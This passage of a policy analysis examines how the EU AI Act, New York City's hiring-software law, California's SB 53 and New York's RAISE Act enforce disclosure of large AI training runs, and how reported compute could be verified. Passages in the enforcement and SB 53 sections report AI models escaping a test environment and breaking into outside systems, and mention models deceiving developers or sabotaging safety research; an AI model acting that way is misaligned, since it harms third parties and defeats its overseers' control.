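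The hardest cases are near the threshold. Suppose a developer expects to use between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how long the model keeps improving. It knows that the model may pass the threshold but can't be sure that it will. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to define the "reasonable certainty" that triggers the duty to notify. The Commission relies on an estimate, which settles most cases, but the developer makes that estimate and can choose 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP from the range without obviously lying.

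Erben and colleagues propose that the notification include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the method behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline. Meta published much of this information about its Llama 3 models after training them, so the request is reasonable for a company that has already planned the run. The range of durations would reveal whether a developer had picked a convenient figure, but only developers that notify would provide that range.

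Contesting the classification this early is difficult because there is no model to test. The developer can compare its design with existing models, and the European Commission says it may consider evidence the developer sends later.

Future training methods could make the fourth point hard to identify. If a developer trains a model continuously, there may be no single decision to begin training. Erben and colleagues suggest instead tying the duty to notify to the decision to adopt a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period. Where one company trains another's model further, they would start the notification period when it becomes reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold.

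### Documents, questions and fines

Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Annex XI of the act requires the documentation to include the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. The AI Office can therefore ask for the compute figure of a model that its developer believes is below 10^25 FLOP, without waiting for a notification.

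Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that undercounts an open model's training compute as 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, also concludes that it doesn't have to keep the record that would reveal the mistake.

The Commission can still ask such a developer for its figures. Article 91 lets it request the required documentation and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).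 It can ask for access to the model through a software interface and to its source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). An evaluation can show what a model is able to do, but it is a poor way to find out how much compute went into training it, so the documents matter more when a compute figure is disputed.

If a developer breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order changes, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion.

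Article 101 applies the 3% maximum fine to model developers that give false answers or fail to answer. Christoph and Steptoe both give a lower maximum for supplying misleading information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives that figure only for developers of AI systems, which the act treats separately from models.

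These fines are large compared with what developers could save by not notifying. On the same assumptions as for the American rule, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million risks a fine about as large as the cost of the run. The weak point is therefore more likely to be the chance of getting caught than the size of the fine, unlike in the American proposal.

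### A year without powers

For the first year the Commission could not compel answers or fine anyone. It still told developers to send notifications "without any further delay", and described this duty as straightforward compared with others in the act. The Commission would assume good faith if a company had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the other duties, but could not carry out all its commitments immediately.

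The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, rather than formal investigations, to discuss how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the office received information from developers during that year, but does not give the number of models involved. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision as very cooperative.

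The grace period made sense for duties such as risk assessment, where developers and officials both had to work out what good practice looks like. It is harder to justify for notification, which requires little more than an estimate of training compute that developers already need to plan their training. The Commission described the duty as straightforward, which suggests that it could have been enforceable from the first day.

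Developers still had some reason to notify. Steptoe warned clients that the AI Office would probably later consider whether they had made their best efforts by August 2025. Developers planning to sell in Europe for years would also have wanted a good relationship with their regulator.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers that the Commission has not named and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that recipients were in the United States, Europe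 and Asia.

The second set shows that breaches of a public duty are easier to detect. Anyone can see on a company's website that the summary is missing, so the AI Office could list possible violators without inside knowledge. Developers send notifications confidentially, so the public cannot see when one is missing.

Neither Mondaq's account nor Borak's mentions questions about training compute. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties that come with that status. The AI Office must therefore have at least a working list of these developers, whether from notifications or its own research. But sixteen months after the duty began, there is no sign of the public list.

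Trade secrets can justify withholding some details, such as the exact compute or the name of a model still in training, but hardly the names of models that companies already sell to millions of people. The Commission could also publish the number of notifications without revealing anything about a particular developer.

The best-known investigation concerns a different duty. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post.

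The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 5 December, the Commission had confirmed only the requests and had not fined anyone under these rules. Any proceedings would examine whether the two companies had properly assessed and reduced risks, and would provide little evidence about whether other companies had failed to report a model.

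### Who does the work

The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is far more than the two people who once handled foreign gift reports at the US Education Department, and the EU unit has far fewer organisations to watch. But it has about one person for each company that received the August requests about training data, and evaluating an advanced model takes much more skill than reading a gift report. Christoph cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The AI Office now also supervises many AI systems whose makers developed the underlying model themselves.

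Outside experts make up for some of the shortage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. It could alert the Commission to an unreported model, but its members would first need to learn that the model exists.

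The public can't easily fill that gap. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says the AI Office's general complaint tool doesn't cover model developers' duties. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, but they usually don't know how much compute was used to train it. The most promising route is an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, similar to the channel IAPS recommended to the US government.

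### Models released before August 2025

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the changes did not affect the start of enforcement for models.

Epoch AI's list of large models can't show whether developers have complied, because it stops at mid-2025 and the deadline for models already on sale in Europe by then has not yet passed.

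The transition can also cover newer products. The European Commission treats all versions that a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, because small updates are hard to distinguish from new models. A version released in December 2026 could fall under the transition if the underlying model was already on the market in July 2025. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details. Even if the Commission published its list now, a reader who found a well-known product missing couldn't be sure that anyone had broken the rules.

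### Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help developers show that they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

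The code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. Signing the code therefore doesn't satisfy that duty. Google, which signed, and Meta, which didn't, both have to notify the Commission of a new large model.

Signing the safety chapter makes a missing notification easier to spot, because a developer that signs commits to sending the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before putting it on the market. If the office receives a report on a model it was never notified about, it can ask the developer why. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the underlying duties, but it hasn't committed to sending this report.

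Companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, as Christoph points out. That seems a sensible use of limited staff, and the office already knows about Meta and can write to it. The arrangement is less effective for a little-known developer that has neither signed the code nor contacted the Commission, because the office may not know about it.

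### Companies and data centres outside the EU

The act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, developers from outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. But those copies contain the developer's own figures, and the chips that could be used to confirm them may be outside the EU.

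The EU AI Act gives officials little help in reaching the chips used to train large models. Mondaq lists inspections of company premises among the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, but not among its powers over models. According to the European Commission, the act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to the developer, so data centre owners have no duty under them to report large customers. Tax authorities were in a similar position before foreign banks had to report accounts.

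The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A company with millions of European customers has a lot to lose if the Commission restricts its model, but one with few could leave the market or not reply. If a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, an order to withdraw the model can't retrieve the copies people already have.

The notification duty does not cover models that never reach the EU market. Internal use counts as reaching the market if the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A developer could argue that neither condition applies to a powerful model that only its own researchers use. If the developer also used that model to train a smaller one for sale, the Commission could reply that the smaller model depended on the larger one.

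A related exemption covers models in research and development before they are on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing. A developer might use the same exemption to argue that it need not give notice of a model still in training. The argument looks weak, because Article 52 requires notice when a developer learns that a model "will" meet the condition. It would be stronger if the developer had not yet decided whether to sell the model in Europe.

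Enforcement against American companies is also politically risky. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, arguing that the rules would not be credible without penalties. If developers expect trade disputes to protect them, the 3% maximum fine will deter them much less than its size suggests.

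Several organisations have since asked EU leaders, in an open letter, to address the reliance on developers' self-reporting. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including how much compute they used (letter summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

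## AI disclosure laws in New York City, California and New York State

California and New York State require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety documents and report incidents, but neither state's law requires them to report training runs. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York State's takes effect in January 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how well developers comply. New York City has an older AI disclosure law that does not cover compute, but researchers have measured how many companies publish what it requires.

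### Bias audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using some of this software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates that they use the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

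The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, though it may be breaking others.

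Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant.

### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked compliance with the law by having 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a determined applicant might. They recorded anything that looked relevant, and the researchers then removed the false matches.

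| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, and only 11 had published both documents. These counts are probably somewhat low because employers may email the notice after someone applies, and the students did not apply for any jobs. When the researchers asked employers what they had missed, 26 replied and two more audits turned up. Employers that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or shops.

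### Why silence could mean anything

The low count does not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law may not have covered all of them. It applies only if an employer uses a tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

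Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping an unfavourable audit private. It may have sent the notice by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but an outsider can't tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance".

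The compliance rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covers. The 14 published audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, but only 7% if 200 did. The Education Department could not calculate a compliance rate for foreign gifts for the same reason, but it could at least demand a university's accounts.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, but this would look the same as a breach in the students' count.

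Employers that did publish audits nearly always reported good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, however, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started, though it may have stopped using the tool.

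Employers have good reason to be selective, since an unfavourable audit gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues argue that such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. The settlement they cite was for $365,000, less than the most the city could theoretically fine an employer in one year. But employers had little reason to expect that fine in 2023, because as far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet complained to the city.

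They recommend that the law cover any tool that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers file their audits in one public place. An outsider could then use a software contract or a job seeker's screenshot to show that the law covers an employer. Other states differ on how much AI must influence a decision before employers have to give notice. Draft rules in Illinois would require notice whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" an employment decision, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notice only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor", so employers there will again have to judge their own reliance on it.

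### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced its law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in a December 2025 audit called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

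The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Nobody has ruled on those 17, and some may be harmless, but the difference is too large for a few borderline judgments to explain. The department had acknowledged that it lacked technical expertise, yet it seldom asked for the help available from the city's technology office.

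All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Publishing nothing is the more serious breach, but even a flawless review of these companies could not have found an employer that had done so. The department checked whether published audits were correct and relied on complaints to find missing ones. Rejected applicants are in a poor position to complain, because someone who received no notice probably doesn't know that software scored the application.

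Accounts differ on whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The review of 32 companies suggests that the Comptroller is right at least about public documents, which anyone can read.

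The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It received so few complaints, and so many of the test calls were misdirected, that it would have had little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and use the technology office more. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

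The department has since gained resources and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases, and that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. In October 2026 the department and two other city agencies warned that a company cannot avoid responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department's largest settlement so far, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay. The new staff could greatly improve enforcement of Local Law 144, but mainly if they start looking at employers that have published nothing.

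### Who is covered by California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original run. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into two stages, though it might have argued that it could under the federal rule proposed in 2024. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or discarded runs, which the European Commission's guidelines explicitly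 cover.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it has not yet used that much compute, as long as it intends to. A company that only fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition refers to computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

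Unlike an employer's reliance on a hiring tool, these criteria are numbers. Revenue is fairly easy to check if a company publishes accounts, but compute is not. If a company releases a capable model and publishes none of the required documents, outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations or broke the law. California's lawmakers seem to have noticed this difficulty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered and whether a company can tell before training begins that it will be.

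### What the developers disclose

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers do not have to include the amount of compute in these reports.

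Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert the state to a powerful model before its release, though usually not before its training. The act requires the office to limit who can see the summaries, but the provisions that create them don't require anyone to assess their contents.

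The gaps are larger for a company with less revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $1 billion from investors, has revenue of $50 million, and spends $140 million on a run of 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer from the first day of training, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or send the quarterly summaries. Unless a serious incident occurs, it doesn't have to disclose anything until it releases the model, and it may never have to if it only uses the model internally.

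The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the internal-use assessments confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Employees are still protected, so an engineer hired through an agency takes a greater risk in reporting a breach than one on the payroll. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.7% of the cost of the start-up's training run and far below what the EU can charge, though several violations could bring the total to millions.

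### The accusation against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026, and its chief executive said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group said the framework requires safeguards for a model in this category against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

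OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

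OpenAI's claim about autonomy rests partly on its own judgment, since the company acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. This casts doubt on the claim but doesn't refute it, because a model can top a ranking without reaching the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

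The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that California has since penalised anyone under the act.

Outsiders could make this accusation because OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its safety report, and they could compare the two. They couldn't do this with a confidential notification under the EU's AI Act. But companies write the frameworks they must follow, which gives them a reason to be vague. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is harder to break than a promise of specific ones. A company can also change its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish the change up to 30 days later.

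SB 53 excuses a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That defence does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse its statements about compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

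OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The incident fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act's definition of such an incident is narrow:

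- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

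A model that breaks into another company's servers and steals data will usually match none of these. The definition covers disasters and one kind of warning sign, but most of the failures officials could learn from hurt nobody.

State attorneys general turned to older laws instead. On 4 August a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI, criticising the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition argues that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. States can use such laws to punish a company after an incident becomes known, but the laws are less useful for discovering incidents.

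Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover a case like Hugging Face's. But the state would not learn of training runs that went smoothly, because their developers would have nothing to report. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers still had time to act.

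From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists very few incidents, the reason could just as easily be the act's narrow definition of an incident as careful developers or missing reports.

### New York State's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill, Hochul wrote, would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought it much closer to California's law. The two now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New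 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

| | California, SB 53 | New York State, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute that defines a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
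| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Notice of a planned training run | Not required | Not required |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the 72-hour deadline, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives New York's fines. A developer covered by both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. Three days is enough to report an incident but often not to explain it, so the first reports may lack detail.

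The choice of regulator could matter more than the deadline. The new office has broad powers to make and enforce rules, so it can clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general see each company's full safety protocol, including the parts hidden from the public. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that under the final act, the new office instead oversees the law and receives the companies' reports. The attorney general can still enforce some duties against large developers, according to Davis Polk.

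### Federal pressure on the states

Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, as Jones Walker notes. A Colorado case suggests how federal pressure can affect enforcement. Colorado's AI Act would have required employers and others to assess the risk of discrimination by AI systems and to notify the people affected. xAI sued in April 2026 to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had joined one against a state AI law. According to the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a judge suspended enforcement that month at the request of all three parties, including Colorado's attorney general. In May the state replaced the act with a more limited one, so the original will never be enforced.

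The federal government was not solely responsible for that result, because Colorado's politicians had been trying to rewrite the act since 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also harder targets in one respect, since the largest developers have mostly accepted them. But according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a draft federal bill made public in June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. Even if it doesn't pass, such a bill gives developers some reason to delay spending on compliance.

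Both states can accept compliance with federal rules in place of their own. California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is about as strict or stricter, and New York's new office can also approve alternatives. In California, a developer that chose the federal standard would have to declare its choice to the state, and any failure to meet that standard would then violate SB 53.

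## How reports of training compute could be checked

A regulator has to check whether a reported compute figure is correct and whether the developer's reports are complete. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking either.

An undeclared training run can use chips that are known or unknown to the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems and points out that a cheat will choose whichever route is least guarded. The chance of catching a cheat is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check will detect the run. Much of this research assumes that the cheat is a government with an intelligence service. A company is usually easier to check, because officials can demand its records and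 punish it for lying.

### Comparing estimates of one run

The easiest check is to compare the estimate based on chips with the one based on the model and its data. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. The EU's AI Office could do this now, since it can demand the inputs to both estimates. But estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so the check would miss an understatement of that size in one of them. A developer could also falsify both sets of inputs so that the two wrong figures agree.

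Electricity use provides a third estimate. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 would have taken about 31 gigawatt-hours. If Meta had reported that much electricity but only 10 million chip-hours, officials would have had good reason to question the report.

The AI Act lets developers estimate the energy consumption they report in their documentation. If a developer bases that estimate on its own count of chip-hours, the estimate gives officials no new information. An electricity bill would be better evidence, though it would also cover anything else running in the building. Nor would it show how efficiently the chips worked, and Baker and colleagues put utilisation between less than 1% and about 90%, depending on the task and equipment.

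Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores, which requires nothing from the developer. The method's errors are large, so it is useful mainly for spot checks on models that developers say are far below the threshold.

### Records held by cloud providers

A cloud provider's billing and maintenance records show which chips each customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. A regulator could use them to make its own hardware estimate. This estimate would be an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the time to run finished models for its own users. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Software can also help recognise training from power use and network traffic. It has done so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but not against customers trying to disguise their work.

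In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors examine cloud providers' allocation logs, bills and usage data. They rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and think the audits could begin within about a year. Their proposal is for American export controls, which did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate it.

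The EU would need a new law to get these records. It would also need help from other countries, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their providers to confirm the figures they report. The AI Office could then concentrate on developers that supply no confirmation. These would probably include developers with something to hide, but also some whose providers had refused.

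These records are much weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, because the provider's log is then the developer's own statement. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on its own machines, without an outside provider. A provider that depends on one developer for much of its income has a similar but weaker reason to protect that developer. In these cases, the regulator needs records from other companies, such as the chip maker's invoices and the electricity supplier's bills, or has to send its own inspectors.

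### Repeating part of the training

A more demanding check is to repeat part of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and code. An inspector picks a random stretch between two consecutive copies, trains the first copy on the same data and compares the result with the second. If the copies form an unbroken chain from the untrained model to the finished one, the developer can't leave out a month of training without creating a gap. The inspector can then add up the computation for every stretch.

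In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a version that needs less computation, originally to help researchers trust each other's results. Their software records a short mathematical fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random sample of the updates. If it repeats 1% of them, it has a 63% chance of picking at least one of 100 false updates, and a 99% chance if there are 500. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Llama 3.1 has about 200 times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that these overheads would stay as low at that size.

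The inspector also needs somewhere to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call for a data centre that every party trusts to secure the model and the data, and concede that this is "a tall order" between rival states. Even a perfect repetition can't reveal a second model if the developer kept no records of it. It may also miss computation outside the chain, such as generating synthetic text.

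### Looking for large customers

A regulator can start looking for undeclared training runs among the few organisations that have enough chips to carry one out. Erben and colleagues describe a rule that would make cloud providers identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute, along with those customers' ultimate owners. Banks already do this under money-laundering laws. Ansari considers such a rule feasible in the near term and describes a version in which the provider tracks only how many chip-hours each customer has used, without looking at the customer's data or code.

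The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers would notify an authority before training, and the cloud provider would check that notification before supplying the chips. This would prevent developers from starting an unreported run on rented hardware. The board considers the scheme technically feasible, but governments would have to require it, and it would have no effect on developers that own their chips.

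*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that identifying cloud customers conflicts with privacy rules. The objection seems weak when the customers are companies renting thousands of chips, although providers would have to name the companies' owners and directors, who are private individuals. The more practical difficulty is that a customer can use a front company to conceal its identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its business records, but expect this to fail against a sophisticated buyer. They also think providers would have to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud.

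### Keeping track of chips and data centres

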